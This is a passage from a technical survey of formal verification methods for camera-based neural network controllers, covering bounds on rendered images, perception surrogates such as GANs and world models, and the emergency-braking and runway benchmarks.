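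A method that bounds each place in the sorted list separately allows both the front blob and the one behind it to be red or green, with an opacity between 0.5 and 0.8. It therefore has to include the case where both are red, which gives up to 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 of red, more than a pixel can show.

AbstractSplat compares the blobs in pairs instead. If blob *i* has colour *cᵢ*, effective opacity *aᵢ* and depth *dᵢ*, the pixel's colour is

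Σᵢ *aᵢ* · *cᵢ* · Πⱼ (1 − *aⱼ* · [*dᵢ* > *dⱼ*]),

where the square bracket equals 1 if blob *j* is in front of blob *i* and 0 otherwise. Each blob appears exactly once in the sum, and only its dimming is uncertain. In the example, red now lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and green between 0.4 and 0.8, which are the exact limits for each colour. The bounds still allow both colours to reach their maximum together, which cannot happen.

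Li and colleagues tested the change on a scene with three blobs. At one pixel, the upper limit for red was 0.653 with sorting and 0.575 with pairs, while the highest value found by sampling was 0.574.

The two formulas differ when two blobs have exactly the same depth. A sorting renderer still puts one of them first, but in the pairwise formula neither dims the other. The published proof that the formulas are equivalent doesn't cover this case. Ties should be rare in a learned scene, and a fixed rule for breaking them would make the formulas agree.

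### What the comparisons cost

Comparing every blob with every other one makes the work at each pixel grow as the square of the number of blobs. The pine-tree scene has 113,368 blobs, which gives 12.9 billion pairs per pixel.

AbstractSplat divides the image into small square tiles and, for each tile, considers only the blobs that can affect it. It also processes the blobs in batches so that the intermediate results fit in a graphics processor's memory. The table shows how these settings affect one image of the pine-tree scene at 48 by 48 pixels.

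| Tile size in pixels | Blobs per batch | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 10,000 | 283 s | 2.2 GB |
| 8 × 8 | 2,000 | 256 s | 10.0 GB |
| 8 × 8 | 10,000 | 110 s | 14.9 GB |
| 8 × 8 | 30,000 | 91 s | 21.5 GB |

With the larger tiles, the program processed 189,054 blobs. If this total includes each blob once for every tile it affects, an average of about 5,300 blobs affect each of the 36 tiles. That gives about 28 million pairs per pixel, several hundred times fewer than for the whole scene.

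Resolution matters much less here than it does for image-invariant regions. Doubling the image's width and height quadrupled the number of pixels, but the computation took less than three times as long. Li and colleagues computed a 200 by 200 pixel image of a real tree stump, modelled as 751,333 blobs, in ten minutes. By the earlier estimate, a camera with that resolution would divide even a 1 cm cube in a simple scene into hundreds of image-invariant regions.

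### AbstractSplat against interval images

The table compares AbstractSplat with the interval images that Li and colleagues computed for the pine-tree and street-map scenes, all at 49 by 49 pixels. The average width of a pixel's colour range uses the same scale as before, where black and white are 1.73 apart.

| Scene and camera position | Movement along each axis | Time, AbstractSplat | Time, interval image | Average width, AbstractSplat | Average width, interval image |
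|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine trees, first | ±1 cm | 125 s | 222 s | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Pine trees, first | ±2 cm | 124 s | 251 s | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Pine trees, second | ±1 cm | 84 s | 110 s | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Pine trees, second | ±2 cm | 88 s | 120 s | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Street map, first | ±1 cm | 105 s | 26 min | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Street map, first | ±3 cm | 111 s | 29 min | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Street map, second | ±1 cm | 108 s | 26 min | 0.11 | 0.10 |
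| Street map, second | ±3 cm | 104 s | 29 min | 0.30 | 0.12 |

AbstractSplat was faster in every case, by a factor of up to about 17. Some of the speedup comes from hardware, since AbstractSplat uses a graphics processor, while the interval-image method depends on Z3 and the Parma Polyhedra Library, which run on ordinary processors. The scenes also differ, because Li and colleagues had to convert the triangles into blobs by training on rendered pictures. The two versions look the same to the eye, but the difference between them has no proven bound, so a guarantee for the blobs does not carry over to the triangles.

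Interval images did better on average, especially for larger movements, but the widest range in any single pixel was often narrower with AbstractSplat, for example 0.66 compared with 1.59 in the first street-map test. This is probably because blobs have soft edges, whereas a pixel at the edge of a triangle switches abruptly from one colour to another.

The drone's 1 cm starting cube allows only ±0.5 cm of movement along each axis, a range over which AbstractSplat should be most precise. At 105 seconds per image, rendering the 403 nodes of CamVerif's first London proof would take about 12 hours, compared with 82 hours for the original proof. But wider colour ranges could leave more commands possible, which would add nodes to the tree.

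Splitting the camera's movement into smaller parts tightens the bounds but takes longer. In a test with the camera moving up to ten metres in either direction, 100 parts took 48 minutes and gave bounds with an average width of 0.47, while 200 parts took 82 minutes and gave 0.41. Random sampling gave 0.18, which is a lower limit on the true width.

The bounds are much looser in some realistic scenes. In a garden with 524,407 blobs, letting the camera move up to 5 cm along one axis gave bounds with an average width of 1.10, almost two-thirds of the distance from black to white. Sampling gave an average width of 0.08. A network verifier could rule out few commands with bounds as wide as 1.10.

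### Turning the camera and changing the scene

AbstractSplat also accepts a range of camera angles, which the interval-image method does not. In the pine-tree scene, covering a rotation of ±0.01 radians (about ±0.6 degrees) took 35 to 67 seconds. The average width was 0.08 at one camera position and 0.33 at the other.

In the street-map scene, a rotation a tenth as large, 0.06 degrees, gave an average width of 0.51. Each pixel of the drone's camera covers about 0.8 degrees, so this rotation would shift the image by less than a tenth of a pixel. Most of that width is therefore probably excess. If the verifier had to cover a 30-degree turn all at once, it would need a very large number of ranges this small.

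The scene can vary too. Li and colleagues shifted two trees by up to a metre, changed their colour and varied their opacity, and AbstractSplat computed ranges that covered the results. A verifier could use this to account for moving obstacles or changing light, which AirVerif and CamVerif exclude.

All these tests concern single images. Li and colleagues did not connect AbstractSplat to a controller and leave the closed loop to future work.

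### Objects that move separately

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, did close the loop, but for much simpler scenes. They tested three standard control problems: swinging a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and controlling Acrobot, a two-link arm. The controller receives a flat drawing of the system and computes how to move the system.

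The method treats the drawing as a stack of cut-outs, each with a mask that marks its pixels. In Acrobot, the first link rotates about a fixed point. The second link also rotates, and it shifts with the end of the first. If the first link is *r* pixels long and at angle θ₁, the shift is (*r* cos θ₁, *r* sin θ₁).

1. For each cut-out, a program called DeepG finds linear bounds on every pixel as the object moves. It fits the bounds to sampled positions and then shifts them until they hold everywhere.
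2. CROWN combines the cut-outs into one image, with each dimming those beneath it. The layers have a fixed order, so the method avoids the depth comparisons that AbstractSplat needs.
3. CROWN carries the bounds through the controller to obtain a range of control actions.
4. The equations of motion turn the possible states and actions into a box that contains every possible next state. The process then repeats from this box.

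The pixel bounds are still functions of the object's movement when they are passed to the controller. If one pixel brightens as its neighbour darkens, both bounds depend on the same angle, and the verifier can use that relation. CamVerif loses the relation because it reduces each pixel to a separate range.

The controllers were fully connected networks with six layers. The largest images had 100 by 100 pixels in three colours, or 30,000 values, about four times as many as the drone's. The table gives the time needed to bound one image, excluding the time to analyse the controller.

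| System | 10 × 10 pixels | 25 × 25 pixels | 50 × 50 pixels | 100 × 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.12 s | 0.36 s | 1.13 s | 4.32 s |
| Cart and pole | 2.48 s | 4.83 s | 5.96 s | 17.28 s |
| Acrobot | 2.34 s | 4.92 s | 6.03 s | 26.20 s |

With a hundred times as many pixels, the computation took 7 to 36 times as long. The computation times are far shorter than those for AbstractSplat, but each drawing contains only a few objects.

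Estornell and colleagues obtained boxes that were useful for several steps but then became increasingly loose. The method keeps only a box after each step, so it discards the information about which action belongs to which state. The boxes for Acrobot grew fastest with the sharpest images, either because those images are harder to bound or because the network trained on them behaves less predictably.

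The method requires a scene that can be split into known objects whose movements in the image are determined by the state. A pendulum on a plain background fits this requirement. A road scene fits less well, because the road changes shape in perspective as the drone flies, and the order in which trees block one another can change.

### Flat surfaces seen from different angles

Perspective is easier to calculate for a flat surface such as a road sign or a runway. A formula called a homography converts each point's position in one photograph of the surface to its position in another. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to bound all the images a moving camera could take, starting from a single photograph instead of a 3D scene.

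The homography is a 3 × 3 matrix,

*H* = *K* · (*R* − *t* · *n*ᵀ/*d*) · *K*⁻¹,

where *K* contains the camera's focal length and image centre, *R* is its rotation and *t* its shift. The surface enters only through its distance *d* and the direction *n* perpendicular to it. If the camera turns without moving, *t* is zero and the surface drops out of the formula, so the formula then holds for scenes of any shape.

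The method finds a pixel's new colour by tracing the pixel back to a point in the original photograph and blending the colours of the nearest pixels. This blending limits how fast the colour can change as the camera moves, whereas the triangle scenes have no such limit.

The method uses this limit to make its bounds sound. It first fits straight lines to sampled colours, then works out how far the true curve could stray beyond them. Suppose a lower line is too high by 0.02 at an angle of 1 degree and by 0.04 at 2 degrees, and this error can change by at most 0.1 per degree. Between the two angles, the error is then at most

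(0.02 + 0.04)/2 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.08.

Lowering the line by 0.08 makes it valid throughout. Checking the halfway angle would usually allow a smaller correction. The guarantee depends on the limit being high enough, and Durand and colleagues' code left out one of the limit's terms until they corrected it in April 2026.

The tests covered networks that classify handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs, using 100 images of each kind and six types of camera movement. The images are only about 30 pixels wide. In each test, the camera turned up to 5 degrees about one axis or moved up to a metre along one axis.

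| Images | Average time to compute the bounds | Average time to verify the network | Timeouts | Proved robust to a sideways turn of up to 5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 42 s | 8 s | 0 | 25% |
| Photographs | 31 min | 41 s | 2 | 7% |
| Traffic signs | 5 min | 89 min | 178 | 0% |

For digits, the share of proofs rose to 76% for turns of up to 1 degree and fell to zero at 10 degrees. Two of the researchers had helped develop an earlier program that handled only simpler movements, such as rotating the picture in its own plane. On photographs rotated by up to 5 degrees, the new program cut the time to compute the bounds from 910 to 99 seconds.

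Durand and colleagues also examined a network that decides whether a runway is visible, using images of 32 by 32 pixels. They proved that its answer stays the same for 16% of the test images when the camera moves by 10 cm, and for 1% when it turns by 1 degree. The network may really fail on some of the other images, but the proof may also have failed because the pixel bounds allow images that no camera would take.

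When the camera moves, the method assumes that the surface is flat and that nothing passes in front of it. The flatness assumption holds for a road but not for the trees beside it. Even when the camera only turns, the edge of the new image shows things outside the original photograph, so the program has to fill that area with made-up pixels. Using a mirror image of the photograph instead of black raised the share of successful proofs from 34% to 42% for turns of up to 2.5 degrees on the small photographs.

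The method checks whether a network gives the same answer for slightly different views of one photograph. A verifier following the drone's flight would need a new starting image at every step, because a photograph taken ten metres from a tree lacks the detail visible from two metres away.

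## What is gained by replacing the camera with a learned model?

The methods so far compute images from an explicit description of the surroundings or from a photograph. With a detailed 3D scene, much of the running time is spent processing its triangles or blobs. A perception surrogate avoids that work. It is a neural network that takes the vehicle's state, such as its position and heading, and produces an image like the one the camera would record there. Engineers train it on pairs of states and images, so nobody has to model the scene by hand.

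A network verifier can analyse the surrogate and the controller together as a single network, as with Santa Cruz and Shoukry's runway camera. The time this takes depends on the two networks and no longer on the number of vertices and edges. A forest takes about as long to verify as an empty road if a network of the same size generates both. But a small network may generate poor images of the forest, and the proof covers only the images it can generate.

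### An aircraft on a runway

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses a surrogate to verify a light aircraft that steers itself along a runway. (The Katz who co-wrote *Reluplex* is a different researcher.) The state is the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. The controller estimates both from a wing camera's picture, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and calculates a steering angle.

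The surrogate comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces images for given states, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The "real" images were 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator.

The same state can produce different images, because a dash of the centre line may or may not be in view. The generator therefore has two extra inputs, called latent variables, to vary the image for a given state. The joined network has four inputs in total, whereas the controller alone has 128.

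1. Divide the possible states into a grid of 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, find the smallest and largest steering angle that the joined network can output for any state in the cell and any values of the latent variables.
3. Use the equations of motion to draw a box around every state the aircraft could reach in one step, and list the cells that the box touches.
4. Mark the cells that lie off the runway, then every cell that can lead to a marked one. The unmarked cells are safe.

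This showed that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its heading error is reasonably small. It settles near the centre line within 16 seconds if it starts within 10 degrees of straight.

Katz and colleagues estimated how much the generator misses by calculating the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. They rejected one generator that produced only the gaps between the centre-line dashes, since a proof based on it would have covered no image with a dash in view. After the first verification runs, they also narrowed the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator produced flawed images near the limits. Their choices therefore partly determined which images the guarantee covered.

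### The cost of rounding to cells

The grid keeps the analysis finite, but each step rounds the reachable states up to whole cells. Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) measured this effect on the runway problem in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*. Starting from one cell, the original method reached 55 cells after two steps. Tracking which steering angle belongs to which state reduced this to 40, and also analysing both steps together, with rounding only at the end, reduced it to 25.

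Unrolling means analysing several steps together. It chains copies of the surrogate, the controller and the equations of motion, and each copy of the surrogate adds its own latent variables. The preprint of the same paper, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), gives the run times in an appendix. Analysing the runway grid took 51 hours with single steps and 3,955 hours, about 77 times as long, with pairs of steps. Using pairs reduced the region where the aircraft finally settles by about a third, from 383 cells to 240.

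### The emergency-braking benchmark

The second problem that Cai and colleagues studied has become a benchmark for this approach. A car must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle ahead. The state consists of the distance to that vehicle, from 0 to 60 metres, and the car's speed, from 0 to 30 metres per second. A 100 by 100 grid divides these ranges into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. One network estimates the distance from a 32 by 32 pixel image, and a second sets the brakes 20 times a second.

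When Cai and colleagues analysed one step at a time, they could not prove any cell safe, not even the one with the slowest speeds and the greatest distances. A car in that cell moves at most 1.5 cm in a step, but if it starts at the near edge, it crosses into the next cell. Rounding then adds all of that next cell, so the analysis allows the car to be at its near edge and to cross again at the next step. Rounding also restores any speed lost to gentle braking. In the analysis, a car moving at 0.3 metres per second can therefore cover almost 60 metres in five seconds.

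Unrolling helps because it rounds less often. Slowing the controller has the same effect, as the results for the grey-image version show.

| Time between roundings | Control rate and steps analysed together | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 20 per second, 1 step | 0 |
| 0.10 s | 20 per second, 2 steps | 384 |
| 0.10 s | 10 per second, 1 step | 390 |
| 0.15 s | 20 per second, 3 steps | 2,669 |
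| 0.20 s | 10 per second, 2 steps | 2,892 |
| 0.20 s | 5 per second, 1 step | 2,859 |
| 0.30 s | 10 per second, 3 steps | 5,739 |
| 0.60 s | 5 per second, 3 steps | 6,035 |

The number of proofs depends almost entirely on the time between roundings. At the original rate, simulation found crashes in 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 cells (38.7%) undecided. At 5 commands per second, only 3.5% were undecided, but a proof for a slower controller does not cover the faster one. (The appendix swaps the labels for 5 and 20 commands per second, as the main text makes clear.)

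These proofs also allow very little variation in the images. In training, each of the generator's four latent variables followed a standard normal distribution, which puts about two-thirds of the values between −1 and 1. The proofs allow only values between −0.01 and 0.01, so the surrogate generates almost the same image every time. A random draw from the training distribution has about one chance in 250 million of putting all four variables in that range. Cai and colleagues say that wider ranges will need further improvements in scalability.

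### One image per state

Geng and colleagues removed the latent variables. Their deterministic world model is a surrogate that generates exactly one image for each state, so the verifier has to bound only the state.

They also trained the model to be most accurate where errors would change the controller's command. To find the pixels that most affected the command, they covered small patches of each training image and measured how much the command changed, then gave errors in those pixels more weight. A second part of the training penalised any difference between the commands for the drawn image and the real one. In a test where a car has to climb a hill, this penalty reduced the average drift from the real trajectories to 0.07% of the range of states, down from 3.05%.

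Geng and colleagues compared their deterministic model with a GAN on four control problems, including a braking car. The bounds on how safely each system behaved were 1.9 to 69 times narrower with their model, and each calculation took a little over half as long as with the GAN.

The GAN's extra images served no purpose in these tests, since the real image depended only on the state. On a road, however, the same distance to the car in front can produce a bright image at noon and a dark one at dusk. A deterministic model generates only one of these images, so a proof that relies on it doesn't cover the other. Geng and colleagues note that their model may not handle large changes in lighting or cluttered backgrounds well.

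### Latent variables with a physical meaning

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reintroduces variation in a form that engineers can interpret. In the colour version of the braking model, the single latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees above the horizon. The state determines the shapes in the image, and the sun's height adjusts brightness and colour by rescaling and shifting the values in the last layers.

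The model has 28,591 parameters and was trained in about 30 seconds on 150 simulated drives. On new images from the same simulated town, its typical pixel error was 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.191 for the GAN that Cai and colleagues used, which has 3.86 million parameters. The comparison is biased towards the new model, because it received the true height of the sun for each image while the GAN's latent variables stayed at zero. The GAN's training images are not public, so they may also have shown different surroundings.

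The proof lets the sun's height change at every step, even from the horizon to overhead in a twentieth of a second. The proof is sound because these cases include every constant height, but the extra cases make verification harder than necessary. The proof does not cover rain, other traffic or a different town.

### Deciding the remaining cells

Akinwande and colleagues also developed a new verification procedure, which follows each cell separately instead of rounding to the grid after every step.

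1. Simulate 5,000 drives from random states in the cell. If one crashes, mark the cell unsafe.
2. Otherwise, bound the distance and speed step by step until the car has certainly stopped or might have crashed.
3. If the result is inconclusive, tighten the bounds and split the cell into smaller ones.
4. For any parts still undecided, analyse several steps together.
5. Finally, work backwards from a collision to find the states that could lead to one. If the car cannot be in any of them at some intermediate step, it is safe.

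The table compares the results. The "crash found" column counts whole cells, although such a cell may also contain safe states.

| Version and verifier | Commands per second | GPU-hours | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN, Cai and colleagues | 20 | unclear | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey GAN, Cai and colleagues | 10 | 374 | 5,739 | 3,521 | 740 |
| Grey GAN, Akinwande and colleagues | 20 | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
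| Colour GAN with attention, Cai and colleagues | 10 | 3,609 | 5,707 | 3,517 | 776 |
| Colour world model, Akinwande and colleagues | 20 | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

A GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor. In their appendix, Cai and colleagues attribute the 374 hours to the controller with 10 commands per second, while Akinwande and colleagues quote the same figure for the faster controller. The hardware also differed, so only large differences in time are meaningful.

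On the grey version, the new procedure decided every cell using the same GAN as before. The 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had already proved safe took less than 10 of the 1,043 GPU-hours, or under 14 seconds each. The cells they had left undecided took about 1,030 hours, an average of 16 minutes each. The backward search proved 3,774 cells safe, more than any other stage. Cai and colleagues' main technique, analysing several steps together, settled only three of the cells that reached that stage, and Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why.

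The colour GAN did not fit in the memory of an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, so they used their own world model for the colour version. They decided more than 80% of the cells in 550 GPU-hours, and have analysed only three of the undecided cells. On the grey version, the first 80% took 160 hours and the last 20% took 880. If the colour version follows the same pattern, it will take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total, or five months on one processor.

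These proofs also have a gap because the program calculates its bounds with ordinary rounded arithmetic, and Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that the bounds remain sound when rounding errors accumulate.

### What attention layers add

For the colour result, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the network that estimates distance. The original network uses attention, in which every part of an image affects how much weight the network gives to every other part. It computes these weights by multiplying image features together and then dividing by a sum of exponentials. Linear bounds on products and quotients are loose when all the quantities vary at once.

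To measure the effect, they gave three distance-estimating networks about 10 GPU-hours each, starting on the same block of 100 cells.

| Distance-estimating network | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Time per proved cell | Average error in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 5 min | 0.38 m |
| Small attention | 112,000 | 55 | 11 min | 0.38 m |
| Full-size attention | 1.73 million | 10 | 58 min | 0.17 m |

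At similar size and accuracy, attention more than doubled the time per cell. The full-size network is more than twice as accurate, so an engineer would probably prefer to install it, but each proof took about 12 times as long as with the convolutional network. At that rate, checking the roughly 6,500 colour cells without a known crash would take about 260 days on one processor.

### Cells multiply with the state

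The surrogate makes verification time independent of the number of triangles, but the verifier still has to process every cell. Each cell in the grey benchmark took about six minutes on average. Adding a third state variable, also divided into 100 parts, would bring the total to a million cells, which would take 12 years on one processor at the same rate.

Geng and colleagues split only the inconclusive cells and tested their method on an ordinary processor. It left 1% and 4% of the starting states undecided on two problems with two state variables and a 400-second limit, and 8% and 56% on two problems with four variables and an 800-second limit.

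Larger cells are harder to verify because they contain more varied images. Geng and colleagues estimated how much of the excess in their bounds came from the surrogate and controller networks rather than the equations of motion. The two networks caused 36% to 62% of it for cells with sides 1% as long as those of the starting region, and 83% to 96% for cells ten times as wide. A tighter verifier would allow larger cells but takes longer on each one. In their tests, the standard method took one to two seconds per cell, and a tighter form of bound propagation took 53 to 98 seconds.

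### Leaving out the image

If the controller acts on an estimate of the vehicle's position, then for some purposes a verifier can use a bound on the error in that estimate instead of images.

*Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied this to a lane-keeping car. The network LaneNet finds the lane markings in 512 by 256 pixel colour images, each containing 55 times as many values as the drone's images. The rest of the software uses the markings to calculate the car's heading and its distance from the lane centre.

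The method divides the car's states into parts and, in each part, fits a linear formula that predicts the average estimate from the true values. It then looks for the largest set of errors around that average for which the car's distance and heading errors do not grow. The car is safe as long as every estimate stays within this set. Calculating each set took 7 to 10 seconds because the program does not analyse LaneNet.

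Hsieh and colleagues tested whether LaneNet's estimates stay within the sets, using at least 300 simulated images per part. If 95% of the estimates fall inside the set, then with 90% confidence the true share is at least 88.8%. They warn that this is not the probability of a safe drive, since real roads may produce a different mix of images. When the car is already centred, nearly any mistake increases its error, so the sets shrink almost to nothing and the method gives its weakest assurance in some of the safest states.

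Other methods count a network's errors instead of setting an upper limit on them. A confusion matrix records how often the network gives each answer for each true state. Suppose a detector misses the car ahead in 50 of 1,000 test images taken from 10 to 15 metres away. A probabilistic model of the braking car can then assume a 5% chance of a miss at each step in that range and calculate the overall probability of a crash. This model can be very small even when the network is large or the scene is complex.

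But the 5% is an estimate from 1,000 images, so the true rate could easily be 4% or 6%, and it may also be higher at 15 metres than at 10. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore replace each probability with a range wide enough to allow for both effects. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model in which the probabilities of moving from one state to the next are known only to lie within given ranges. They prove that, with high probability over the choice of test data, the model does not overstate the chance of safety. They tested it on automatic braking with the object detector YOLO11 in a driving simulator.

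Test data from one environment may not represent another. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) check for this by collecting data in the new environment and calculating how likely it is that its error rates lie within the ranges found in the original one. The guarantee then includes both a confidence and a safety probability, for example 90% confidence that the system is safe with a probability of at least 99%. The confidence falls if the new environment differs too much.

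The model draws new environmental conditions at every step, but the conditions that cause real errors may persist from one image to the next. If a detector misses 5% of the time and the misses are independent, the probability of ten misses in a row is about one in ten trillion. If a low sun causes the misses and stays in view for all ten images, the probability could be close to 5%.
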